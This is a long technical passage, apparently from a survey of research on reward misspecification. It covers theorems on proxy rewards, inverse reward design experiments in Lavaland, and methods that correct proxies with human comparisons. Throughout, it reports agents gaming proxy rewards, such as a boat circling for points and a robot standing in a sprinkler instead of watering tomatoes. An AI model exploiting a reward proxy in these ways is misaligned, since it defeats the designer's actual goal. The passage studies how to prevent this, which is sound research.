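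An attainability of one in a million may be much too high for a complete record, because an agent can hardly ever produce one exact sequence of future logs. So p would be tiny, and the minimum would be enormous even if 1% of records were safe. The first theorem gives this result only because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, learning that one record is safe gives the agent no information about another that differs from it by a single timestamp.

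Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer a second theorem, which assumes that outcomes fall into clusters the agent knows in advance. All outcomes in a cluster have the same true reward, so the agent generalises perfectly within a cluster but not at all between clusters. The formula for the minimum stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a given cluster.

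They argue that this makes little difference, since similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, where the environment involves no chance and the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cluster is exactly as hard to reach as any single outcome in it, so the multiplier does not change.

That extreme case is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that a cluster contains 1,000 outcomes and that each is attainable one time in a million, independently of the others. The agent can then reach the cluster about one time in 1,000, and the minimum drops from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. A cluster as broad as "the grid runs much as it does today" would contain a vast number of records. An agent could probably reach it in almost any environment, and the multiplier would then nearly disappear. The theorem would no longer show that a safe reward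 is hard to write, though writing one could still be hard for other reasons.

Marklund and colleagues say that their clusters are unlikely to describe the real world exactly, and they leave other forms of generalisation to future work. The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of which outcomes are attainable, and that the designer cannot revise the proxy later. They suggest dropping the last assumption in practice. The designer could correct the agent while watching it act, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it might learn what people want from the environment.

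### Why limited optimisation can still help

Their third theorem concerns agents that don't optimise the proxy fully. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. It then shifts its choice towards policies with higher proxy reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting mixture. A parameter λ (lambda) sets how much the proxy counts compared with the penalty, and so how hard the agent optimises.

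Marklund and colleagues proved that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ let the agent do better than the uninformed starting point. The only condition is that some of the starting policies are sometimes truly better than others. They call this result Goldilocks' law.

The proof builds a proxy from a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. When λ is zero, the agent ignores the proxy. As λ starts to rise, the agent slightly favours policies with a high proxy reward. These policies are slightly better on average, because the proxy includes some of the true reward and the noise cancels out. This noise causes problems only when the agent searches hard enough to find the outcomes where the noise is largest.

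The a and b example is similar, because the first 30 units the robot moves are beneficial. In experiments, true reward has also risen and then collapsed as an agent optimised a proxy, including when the proxy was learned from human judgements.

The theorem is of limited help to a designer. It shows that a good value of λ exists but not how to find it, and the improvement may be tiny. The noise in the proof is also unrelated to the true reward, whereas a designer who forgets an attribute makes the same mistake everywhere. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a trained policy close to an earlier one or by stopping training early, but Marklund and colleagues point out that both methods give up some of what a more capable agent could achieve.

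### Tasks that have no exact reward

The theory so far assumes that a true reward exists. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that for some tasks, none exists in the standard form, called a Markov reward. A Markov reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier events.

In a small example, a robot waters one of two plants, A or B, on each of two days, and each plant should get water once. The state records only which day it is, so the designer chooses four rewards, one for each plant on each day. The returns of the two acceptable plans, A then B and B then A, add up to the sum of all four rewards. So do the returns of the two unacceptable plans, A twice and B twice. Therefore, no choice of rewards can make both acceptable plans score higher than both unacceptable ones.

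Abel and colleagues give an abstract version of this example and a more natural one, in which the agent must always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. The difficulty comes partly from how the designer describes the state. If the robot's state also recorded which plant it watered on the first day, the designer could reward watering the other plant on the second. But adding history to the state gives the agent many more states to learn about.

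Some of the other counterexamples matter less. In one, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also examines, the designer prefers one policy to another, though the two differ only in what they do in a state that neither ever reaches. Few designers would mind that no reward can express this preference.

Abel and colleagues tested how common this problem is by generating small environments, most with four states and three actions, and picking sets of acceptable policies at random. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no exact reward. Exact rewards became rarer as the acceptable policies became less alike. Randomly chosen sets are probably stranger than the goals people have, so these experiments don't show how often a real task would lack an exact reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers more familiar goals, including ones with several objectives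 or a particular attitude to risk, and gives conditions for telling when a standard reward can express them.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient method that takes a description of the environment and the acceptable policies and either returns an exact reward or reports that none exists. It turns the task into a set of linear inequalities, much like those for the two plants, and solves them. This helps designers of small systems, but the input is hard to supply. An environment with 100 states and four actions has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰, and someone has to decide which are acceptable.

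They also proved that a task can have an exact reward in each of two environments but no single reward that is exact in both. A designer who doesn't know exactly where the agent will work may therefore have to settle for a proxy, even with a clear idea of the task. This applies to anyone who trains a driving agent in a simulator and then puts it on a road.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A designer who can't write an exact reward might hope for a proxy where a change of policy that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this property formally. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies whose returns they rank in opposite orders, and unhackable if no such pair exists. An unhackable proxy may still rank two policies as equal when one has a higher true return.

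Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. The kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms, so any gain in the proxy is worth at least as much as the loss from neglecting the kitchen.

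Rounding off the values can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 for the attic and bedroom together and 1 for the kitchen alone, although the attic and bedroom are worth only 2.5. A designer would have to know the true values fairly well to tell these cases apart.

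An unhackable reward can still lead to a poor result. The robot that gets nothing for the kitchen has no reason to clean it, and may earn a true reward of 2 when it could have earned 3. A reward that is the same for every policy is also unhackable, but an agent learns nothing from it.

Even this modest standard is nearly impossible to meet once the agent can act at random. The proxy for the attic and bedroom, for example, becomes hackable if the robot can choose how likely it is to clean each room. A robot that cleans only the attic, one time in ten, has an expected proxy reward and an expected true reward of 0.1. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, even though the second has the higher true reward.

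Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of each action's reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. Small changes to a policy can shift these frequencies in every direction that the environment permits. Unless one return is constant or both increase in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other.

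Limiting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness, does not help, because both sets still allow small shifts in every direction. A finite set has gaps between its policies, and Skalse and colleagues proved that some unhackable proxy then exists that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. It also finds that a finite set of policies gives no similar assurance when the agent has the right reward but an inaccurate model of its environment.

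The definition is strict because a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference between the two and however unlikely the agent is to find them. A proxy within ε of the true reward at every step can still be hackable, but by the same reasoning as before, no switch that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by more than 2εH. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and suggest ignoring differences below some small amount. They also point out that some misrankings hardly matter. A dishwashing robot's reward would misrank a policy that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty, but the robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid counting such cases by comparing against a reference policy.

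A hackable proxy could mislead an agent but won't necessarily do so. Skalse and colleagues note that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice up to 2022. They recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a safe setting, then testing the policy itself before relying on it.

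## Treating the written reward as evidence: the Lavaland experiments

The agents described so far took their reward functions literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed an agent that treats the written formula as evidence about the true reward. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works in them, so the agent should not assume the formula means anything in situations the designer never considered.

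In the Lavaland example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to drive to a target over dirt and grass. Her reward favours short trips and prefers dirt to grass. The robot later meets lava, which Alice never thought of, and drives into it because the reward gives lava an arbitrary value. None of the maps Alice had considered contained lava, so a reward with a heavy penalty for it would have produced the same behaviour on all of them, and the reward she wrote is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

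### The reward design problem and its inverse

A reward design problem has four parts: the true reward, a model of the environment where the designer expects the agent to work, the set of proxy rewards she could write, and a model of how the agent would behave under each proxy. Her task is to choose the proxy that leads the agent to earn the highest true return. Singh and colleagues introduced the problem to study limited agents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied it to a limited designer, whose proxy differs from the true reward by mistake.

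In inverse reward design, the agent knows the proxy and everything else about the problem except the true reward. It has a set of candidates for the true reward and has to work out how likely each one is.

To reason backwards from the proxy, the agent needs a model of how designers choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better its behaviour is in the training environment, as judged by the true reward:

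P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the proxy's behaviour in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) sets how good the designer is at writing proxies. If β is 0, she is equally likely to write any proxy. When one proxy leads to behaviour that earns 2 more points of true reward than another's, she is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to write the better one if β is 1, and about 400 times as likely if β is 3.

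Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate, called the posterior:

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × true return of the proxy's behaviour in training) / Z

P(true reward) is the prior, the probability the agent gave the candidate before seeing the proxy. Z is the normalising constant, which adds up the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. The agent can't leave Z out, because Z differs between candidates. Without it, adding 100 points to every trajectory would make a candidate look far more likely, although the ranking of trajectories would stay the same.

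Z is hard to compute because the designer could usually have written infinitely many proxies, and the agent has to solve a planning problem to find out how it would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums the exponential over a limited sample of proxies. The other sums over trajectories instead, an approach taken from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The agent works out what it would do in training under Alice's proxy, then treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times. The numbers in her formula affect this version only through the behaviour they lead to in training.

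### An example with three lava weights

Suppose each move subtracts 1 from the reward and the robot is unsure about two weights. Entering a grass square may subtract another 2 or nothing more, and entering a lava square may add −10, 0 or +10. At first, the robot treats all combinations as equally likely. On the training map, it can reach the target in six moves over dirt or in four moves that cross two grass squares. It takes the dirt route under Alice's proxy.

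If grass truly costs 2, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −8. If grass costs nothing, they are worth −6 and −4. To keep the sum short, suppose Alice could have written only two proxies, one for each route, and β is 1. If she dislikes grass, the probability that she writes the dirt proxy is

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.88.

If she doesn't mind grass, the probability is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.12. The agent considered both possibilities equally likely beforehand, so it is now 88% sure that she dislikes grass.

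The agent has learned nothing about lava because neither route contains any. The lava weight therefore doesn't affect either return, so the values −10, 0 and +10 each keep their probability of one third.

On the test map, the robot can reach the target in four moves that include one lava square, or in six moves around it.

| Lava weight | Through the lava | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −6 |
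| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| +10 | 6 | −6 |
| Average | −4 | −6 |
| Worst case | −14 | −6 |

An agent that takes the proxy literally uses a lava weight of 0 and drives through the lava. An agent that knows it is uncertain about the weight but maximises its expected return also drives through, because the average return for that route is still −4. Only an agent that compares the worst cases goes around. Uncertainty about the reward therefore protects the agent only if its planner is also risk-averse.

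### Planning for the worst case

In the worst-case planning that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used, the agent's choice can depend on which action counts as 0. Adding a constant to a candidate reward function doesn't change which action is best under it, but it can change which action has the best worst case across candidates. Suppose action A is 6 points better than action B under one candidate and 1 point worse under another. If B counts as 0 under both, the worst case for A is −1, so the agent chooses B. If A counts as 0 under both, the worst case for B is −6, so the agent chooses A. The agent chooses the action that counts as 0 unless the other is better under every candidate.

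The designer therefore has to choose a reference point. If it is the starting position, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. If it is the average behaviour from training, the robot prefers whatever resembles training. The second choice did best in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, and expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

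The planner also worked better when it took the worst case separately at each step instead of once for a whole trajectory. It had only a limited sample of candidate rewards, and perhaps no single one gave every type of terrain a low reward.

### What happened in Lavaland

Lavaland is a grid of dirt, grass, target and lava squares. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, both for their agent and for one that took the proxy literally.

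In the simplest version, the agent had a feature for each terrain, including lava, as in the example above. Another version imitated reward hacking with two sensors that agreed about every square in training. At test time, the first sensor read lava as grass and the second read it as the target. A literal agent whose proxy relied on the second sensor would head for the lava if it was closer than the real target. The new agent inferred that a proxy relying on the first sensor would have done just as well in training, so it went to the square that both sensors read as the target.

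Both versions are unrealistic, because a designer who forgets about lava is unlikely to build a lava feature. In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The proxy was meant to give 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one of these versions, the researchers fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of those terrains. In the other, a classifier labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy rewarded the label. Both methods gave lava squares an arbitrary value.

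The new agent avoided lava reliably in the simple versions and did about as well with the fitted formula. With the classifier, both agents entered lava much more often. One lava square that the classifier mistakes for the target is enough to lead the literal agent into lava. If a map has five lava squares, each with a one-in-three chance of being mistaken for the target, the probability of at least one mistake is 1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%. The new agent also struggled, because it considered only behaviour on the already labelled map and had to infer its uncertainty about the raw measurements from that.

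These results show that the inference and the planner can work together, but the measure favors caution so heavily that a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The experiments also did not test the assumption about designers, because no designer wrote the proxy rewards. The researchers drew them at random in the simple versions and set their values by hand in the harder ones.

### When the designer is wrong in training

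Inverse reward design protects against mistakes that appear only in new situations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the CoastRunners boat as motivation, but the boat learned to circle in the lagoon in the same game it trained on. Under their model of designers, an agent would find that circling earned the highest score in training and treat this as evidence that Clark and Amodei wanted it to circle. The traffic agent that blocked the on-ramp would reach a similar conclusion about blocking.

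A better model of what the designer expected might help. If she imagined a boat racing as people do, the agent should learn from the race she imagined, not from what the boat did in the lagoon. The problem's definition allows for this because it includes the designer's own model of the agent. But the version Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested assumes she correctly foresees the agent's nearly optimal behaviour, and the designers of these rewards did not.

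Many of the rewards experts wrote for Hungry Thirsty worked only in some layouts, as the method assumes, but some failed even in the easy layouts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats a designer's errors as random, when real designers may repeat the same kind of error.

The method also assumes that at least one candidate reward is close to the true one. In these experiments, every candidate was a weighted sum of features. If the robot recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what Alice wants.

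Caution can lose reward even when all these assumptions hold. In the example above, going around the unfamiliar square gives up 2 points if it is harmless and 12 if it is worth +10. A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the agent would eventually have to ask the designer questions.

### Writing one reward per environment

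A designer can also supply more evidence by writing several rewards. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward for each training environment. Their method treats each written reward as evidence about a single true reward and multiplies the probabilities together.

Suppose any grass penalty from 2 to 5 gives the right path on one map, and any from 1 to 3 does so on another. A designer who writes one reward for both maps has to find a penalty between 2 and 3, and a change that fixes one map may break the other. If she writes a separate reward for each map, she can use any penalty in that map's wider range and leave the method to find the overlap.

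Thirty people recruited online tried both approaches on five grid maps, using sliders to set the weights. Another 60 set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Ratner and colleagues compared the resulting rewards in new environments by regret, the true return an agent loses relative to the best policy. On average across the two studies, people who wrote separate rewards took 51.4% less time and rated the process 84.6% higher for ease of use, and their final rewards led to 69.8% less regret.

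Some of this improvement could have come from the inference alone, so Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the single rewards. That reduced regret, but the separate rewards still did better.

The studies are among the few direct measurements of how much easier an approximate reward is to write. On the grid maps, writing five rewards that each had to work in one place took less time in total than writing one reward that had to work in all five. However, the participants already had a list of features and could see the path they were supposed to produce, so they didn't have to decide what mattered or what good behaviour looked like. The studies therefore measured only the difficulty of choosing weights.

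In further experiments, Ratner and colleagues found that separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. Both methods were easy when each map had two terrains, and when each had all five, the designer still had to weigh every terrain at once. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Across these experiments, writing separate rewards took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret.

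Multiplying probabilities can go wrong if the rewards conflict. Suppose one reward suggests a grass penalty of about 1 and another suggests about 9, with equally wide bell curves of uncertainty. Their product is a narrower bell curve centred on 5, so the agent becomes more confident in a value that neither reward supports. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) presents a method that falls back on a wider range of candidates when two rewards disagree. In the paper's tests, which used only a toy environment, every method, including the new one, had to trade caution against how much it learned from the rewards.

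### Asking the designer

Even a perfect designer gives the agent limited information, because a reward that works in training shows only which behaviour she considers best there. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an assistant that buys plane tickets. Alice adjusts its reward until it picks the ticket she wants, a $7 nonstop daytime flight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly picked one, and it later buys a cheap overnight ticket. Even another person couldn't tell from her first choice how much she would pay to avoid flying at night.

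Their method therefore asks her to choose between two imperfect rewards. One would lead the assistant to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, so the assistant learns that avoiding an overnight flight matters more to her than saving $2.

Such questions can reveal much more than a single finished reward. Choosing the best of ten rewards has ten possible outcomes, while comparing them two at a time can reveal which of about 3.6 million complete rankings is correct. The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain. A question can be a short list of rewards to choose from, or a request to set one or a few weights while the others stay fixed.

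In tests with flights and a grid world, small questions led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, even when Mindermann and colleagues picked the questions at random. The method often recovered the true reward completely. But they tested it only with a simulated designer, which answered using the same model and β that the method used to interpret the answers, so the method would probably do worse with real people.

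The experiments also tested an agent whose candidate rewards didn't include the true one. Features interacted in the simulated designer's true reward, so no simple weighted sum could express it. An agent that considered only weighted sums became confident about the reward but still had high regret on new maps. A planner that is cautious only where it is uncertain would give little protection against this.

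Such questions also can't reveal the true reward's weight on lava if no training map contains any. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot propose new environments as well. After the designer gives each reward, the robot searches for an environment where it would learn the most about the true reward from the designer's next answer. The current reward often fails in these environments, although the method doesn't look for failures directly.

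One set of experiments used a simulated car merging into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. With simulated designers, the proposed environments reduced regret faster than random ones or those where the obstacles were closest to the car. Some useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash.

He and Dragan then worked with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who produced 36 reward designs. The researchers had no true reward for comparison, so they counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The proposed environments led to rewards with the fewest violations on average. In some of the cases that experts rated as the clearest failures, the car narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any of the seven rules, so a designer who searched only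 for violations would not have found them.

This could have helped Alice, but only if someone had put lava in the simulator. According to He and Dragan, their method works best when the environments available for design include everything the robot will meet later.

### The cost of planning, and work since 2025

For each proposal, He and Dragan's robot had to plan a drive for every combination of 64 environments and 500 candidate rewards, or 32,000 drives in all. This took about four minutes, because the robot could plan hundreds of drives at once. Planning them one by one at the speed He and Dragan report would have taken about three and a half hours. These drives lasted only ten time steps, and the robot knew exactly how the car would move. If an agent had to spend an hour learning each behaviour by trial and error, a single proposal would take more than three and a half years.

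This is probably one reason nobody appears to have scaled inverse reward design to large tasks since 2025. Researchers have instead developed parts of the idea. *CRED* (2026) also chooses environments for their value as evidence, but people compare trajectories in them instead of writing rewards. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, don't use probabilities. They keep the region of weights that agrees with every comparison a person has made, and narrow it with further questions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* keeps the worst-case planning by training agents against the least favourable reward.

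*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how caution affects agents that infer a reward from expert demonstrations. Planning for the worst 10% of cases improved results in those cases but lowered the average return, whichever method was used to infer the reward. The demonstrations covered at most 25 states, so the agent remained unsure about many others. The truly best policy did poorly when judged by the agent's own beliefs, especially in the worst cases, because it did not avoid unfamiliar states.

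## Correcting a proxy with a few human comparisons

Inverse reward design has the agent reason about hundreds of rewards its designer might have meant. Two other methods start from a single proxy that the designer knows or suspects is wrong. One keeps the proxy but holds the agent close to a reference policy, which is an existing policy that people consider safe. The other changes the proxy using people's judgements about which of two runs is better.

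### Holding the agent close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues express their definition of a correlated proxy as a formula. Let the reference policy run, and record the proxy reward and the true reward at every step. Subtract from each reward its average, and divide by its standard deviation, which measures how widely it varies. The proxy is r-correlated if

average of (scaled proxy reward × scaled true reward) = r,

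with r above 0. This is the Pearson correlation, taken over single steps of the reference policy, whereas Pan and colleagues compared whole runs. The definition puts no limit on the proxy's error in situations the reference policy never reaches, such as a permanently blocked on-ramp.

To get a guarantee from this, Laidlaw and colleagues use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence to measure how far a new policy has moved from the reference policy. For each combination of situation and action, they divide the share of time the new policy spends on it by the share the reference policy spends on it. They then average this ratio over the new policy's steps and subtract 1. Two identical policies have a divergence of 0. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in an unusual situation, a policy that spends 10% of its time there has a divergence of about 0.8, and one that spends half its time there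 has a divergence of about 24.

Measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned. The guarantee is then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent gains 1 on the proxy with a divergence of 1.25. Its true gain is at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.12)/0.8 ≈ 0.41. If the same proxy gain comes with a divergence of 5, the lower bound falls to −0.43, so the new policy may be worse than the old one.

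The agent therefore trains on the proxy return minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, and the penalty is heavier when the correlation is weaker. This doesn't ensure an improvement, because the right-hand side may not be above zero for any policy. But it is exactly zero for the reference policy, so an agent that fully maximised it could not do worse than the reference.

### Why visited states matter

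Developers of language models usually use a simpler penalty, based on how much the agent's choice of action in each situation differs from the reference policy's. Small differences can add up, as with the slightly low doses of insulin. Suppose a careful driver has a 0.01% chance at each step of turning into a dead end that it can't leave, and the trained agent has a 1% chance. Their choices at any one step are almost the same. But after 100 steps, the agent is in the dead end with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, compared with about 1% for the careful driver. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a minimum true reward.

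They also prefer χ² to the more common KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio. In the earlier example, raising the time spent in the unusual situation from 10% to 50% multiplies the KL divergence by 11 and the χ² divergence by 30, so χ² penalizes large departures more heavily. They can't count visits to every situation in a large simulator, so they train a second network to tell the two policies' steps apart and estimate the ratio from its output.

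This penalty worked well in the traffic and insulin tasks, but in the COVID task it achieved only 11% of the improvement over the reference policy that an agent trained on the true reward achieved. The best of the other penalties on visited states achieved 21%. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a toy grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered. The reference policy scored 5.86, an agent trained on the proxy alone scored 2.35, and the penalised agent scored 9.17. An agent trained on the true reward scored 8.54, so it had evidently not found the best policy.

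### Planning for the worst correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses the same definition but treats the given proxy with more suspicion. The true reward could be any reward that has correlation r with the proxy on the reference policy's steps, so the agent maximises its return under the least favourable of them. Write p for the proxy gain, in the same units as before. The worst case is

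true gain = r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

The last square root measures the part of the agent's departure from the reference policy that pursuing the proxy doesn't account for. In the example with a divergence of 1.25, the formula gives 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, while the earlier formula guaranteed 0.41. Both formulas reach zero at the same point, so they show the same policies are sure to beat the reference, but the newer one gives a tighter bound on the gain.

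In five tasks, the robust agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained by the earlier method, and their true returns were competitive. The better worst-case returns are not very surprising, because the robust agents were trained to maximise them. A more informative test used 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and COVID tasks. Over a wide range of correlations, the robust agents' returns were higher on average and varied less.

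Part of the improvement came from longer training of the network that compares the two policies. The earlier method trained this network too little, so its agents still strayed into situations that the reference policy never reached. With longer training, the earlier method became more robust too.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known attributes. It identifies the weights that would hurt the trained policy most, so the designer can see where the proxy is vulnerable. But it did less well when the true reward included attributes missing from the list, and missing attributes are the most common fault in the proxies covered so far.

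The designer still has to supply r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, the researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. A designer could do the same, though the researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to find the best value.

Both methods make the agent safer by keeping it near behaviour that somebody already knows how to produce. The correlation gives no information about situations the reference policy never reaches. The reward there could be arbitrarily low, so the agent has to avoid those situations even if they are excellent. In the COVID task, even the best of these penalties kept the agent from achieving about four fifths of the possible improvement. A designer can loosen the penalty, but that also lets the agent exploit the proxy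 again.

### Adding a correction to the proxy

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, therefore change the reward itself. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a correction g to the proxy:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

The correction, g, depends on the transition, meaning the state, the action and the next state. It starts at zero for every transition, so if the proxy is right about most of them, g has to change for only a few.

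In each round, an agent trains on the current repaired reward. A person then compares runs by this agent with runs by a reference policy and says which run in each pair is better. A neural network learns a new g from all the comparisons made so far, and the next round begins. To connect comparisons with rewards, the method assumes that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(return 1 − return 2)),

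so a run that is 2 points better wins about 88% of the time.

The network learns g by minimising a loss with three parts. Write g(run) for the total correction along a run:

loss = disagreement with the comparisons

+ λ₁ × average of [g(run 1)² + g(run 2)²] over pairs the proxy ranked correctly

+ λ₂ × average of g(better run)² over pairs the proxy ranked wrongly

### How the repair works on the tomato grid

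Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a harder layout of the tomato grid. The robot earns true reward only the first time it reaches each tomato, and the reference policy waters three tomatoes and ignores the rest. In a made-up example to illustrate each part of the loss, a newly watered tomato gives 1 under both rewards, and each step in the sprinkler gives 1 under the proxy and 0 under the true reward. An agent trained on the proxy waters one tomato on the way to the sprinkler and then stands in it for 90 steps, for a proxy return of 91 and a true return of 1. The reference policy's run returns 3 under both rewards, so a person prefers it, but the proxy wrongly ranks it lower.

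The first part of the loss pushes g to reverse the ranking, which it can do in two ways. It can add 30 for each of the three tomatoes that the reference policy waters, which raises that run's return to 93, or it can subtract 1 for each step in the sprinkler, which lowers the agent's return to 1. Under the first correction, the agent would water those three tomatoes and then return to the sprinkler, because any other tomato is worth no more than a single step there. Under the second, the agent has a reason to water all the tomatoes, because only they earn reward. The third part of the loss favours the second correction by penalising changes to the better run's rewards.

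Suppose the agent now waters six tomatoes. A person prefers this to the reference run, and the original proxy also ranks it higher, 6 to 3. The second part of the loss then keeps g near zero on both runs. Without it, the network could keep adjusting rewards that were already right to fit the comparisons slightly more closely.

Both added parts assume that proxies reward bad behaviour more often than they penalise good behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this is true of most known cases of reward hacking. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, in case the assumption is wrong. With a proxy that penalised visiting some of the tomatoes, the method still came close to the best policy but needed more comparisons.

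Other methods had trouble with this small grid. One agent learned its entire reward function from comparisons. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned function rewarded it for being on a tomato square, whether or not the tomato was already watered, so the agent stayed on one square.

Residual reward modelling (Cao et al., 2025) also adds a learned correction to a proxy, but it compares the agent's runs only with one another. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it, all of those runs went to the sprinkler. The preferred runs passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward for that route, and the agent never explored the upper half of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the method had worked well for robots handling objects, and suspect that the proxies in those tasks already led to real progress.

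### Results in four tasks

The experiments used the tomato grid and the traffic, COVID and insulin simulators. In the insulin task, the true goal was health. A program, rather than people, compared the runs using the true reward, with some random error.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with learning a reward from scratch, residual reward modelling, versions of both that also kept the agent close to the reference policy, and the penalty from Laidlaw and colleagues with the proxy unchanged. They used the true reward to choose the best settings for the penalties, an advantage they did not give their own method.

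After two rounds, repair led to higher true returns than every alternative in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, traffic control, learning a reward from scratch did equally well. By the end, repair had matched or beaten every alternative in all four tasks and clearly outperformed the reference policy. It was also steadier in every task except insulin. With the other methods, true returns often fell after new comparisons, and a designer who can't see the true reward wouldn't know when to stop.

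These results came from three independent runs, each with a different random seed, which is very few for methods this erratic. A later revision of the paper added six more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dropped the two best and two worst results and averaged the other five. In every task except traffic, repair was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round. No alternative was significantly better than repair once the comparisons had begun.

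Requiring a significant result in only one of several rounds is a lenient standard. More convincingly, repair's average was at least as high as every alternative's in every round from the second onwards. However, the extra seeds covered fewer rounds in the three larger simulators, so there is less evidence about final performance there.

Repair benefited from both its choice of comparisons and its loss. With only the first part of the loss, repair was less stable and led to lower true returns in all four tasks. The residual method, when given the full loss, learned as efficiently as repair only in the traffic task.

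In further tests, the researchers replaced the designer's inputs with random ones. When they started the grid task from a random neural network instead of a proxy, repair didn't come close to the best policy, and they conclude that learning from scratch is probably better then. Replacing the reference policy with a random one made little difference. Even a bad reference policy can provide the useful contrast with the agent's behavior that repair needs.

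A repaired reward is still a proxy, so optimisation still has to be limited. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on the repaired rewards for longer than they had trained agents during the repair. True returns held steady or improved in the traffic and COVID tasks, but eventually declined in the insulin task. The comparisons had corrected faults that agents found during the repair, and longer training probably exposed others. The researchers advise training a new agent for no longer than the agents used in the repair.

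### What the guarantees cover

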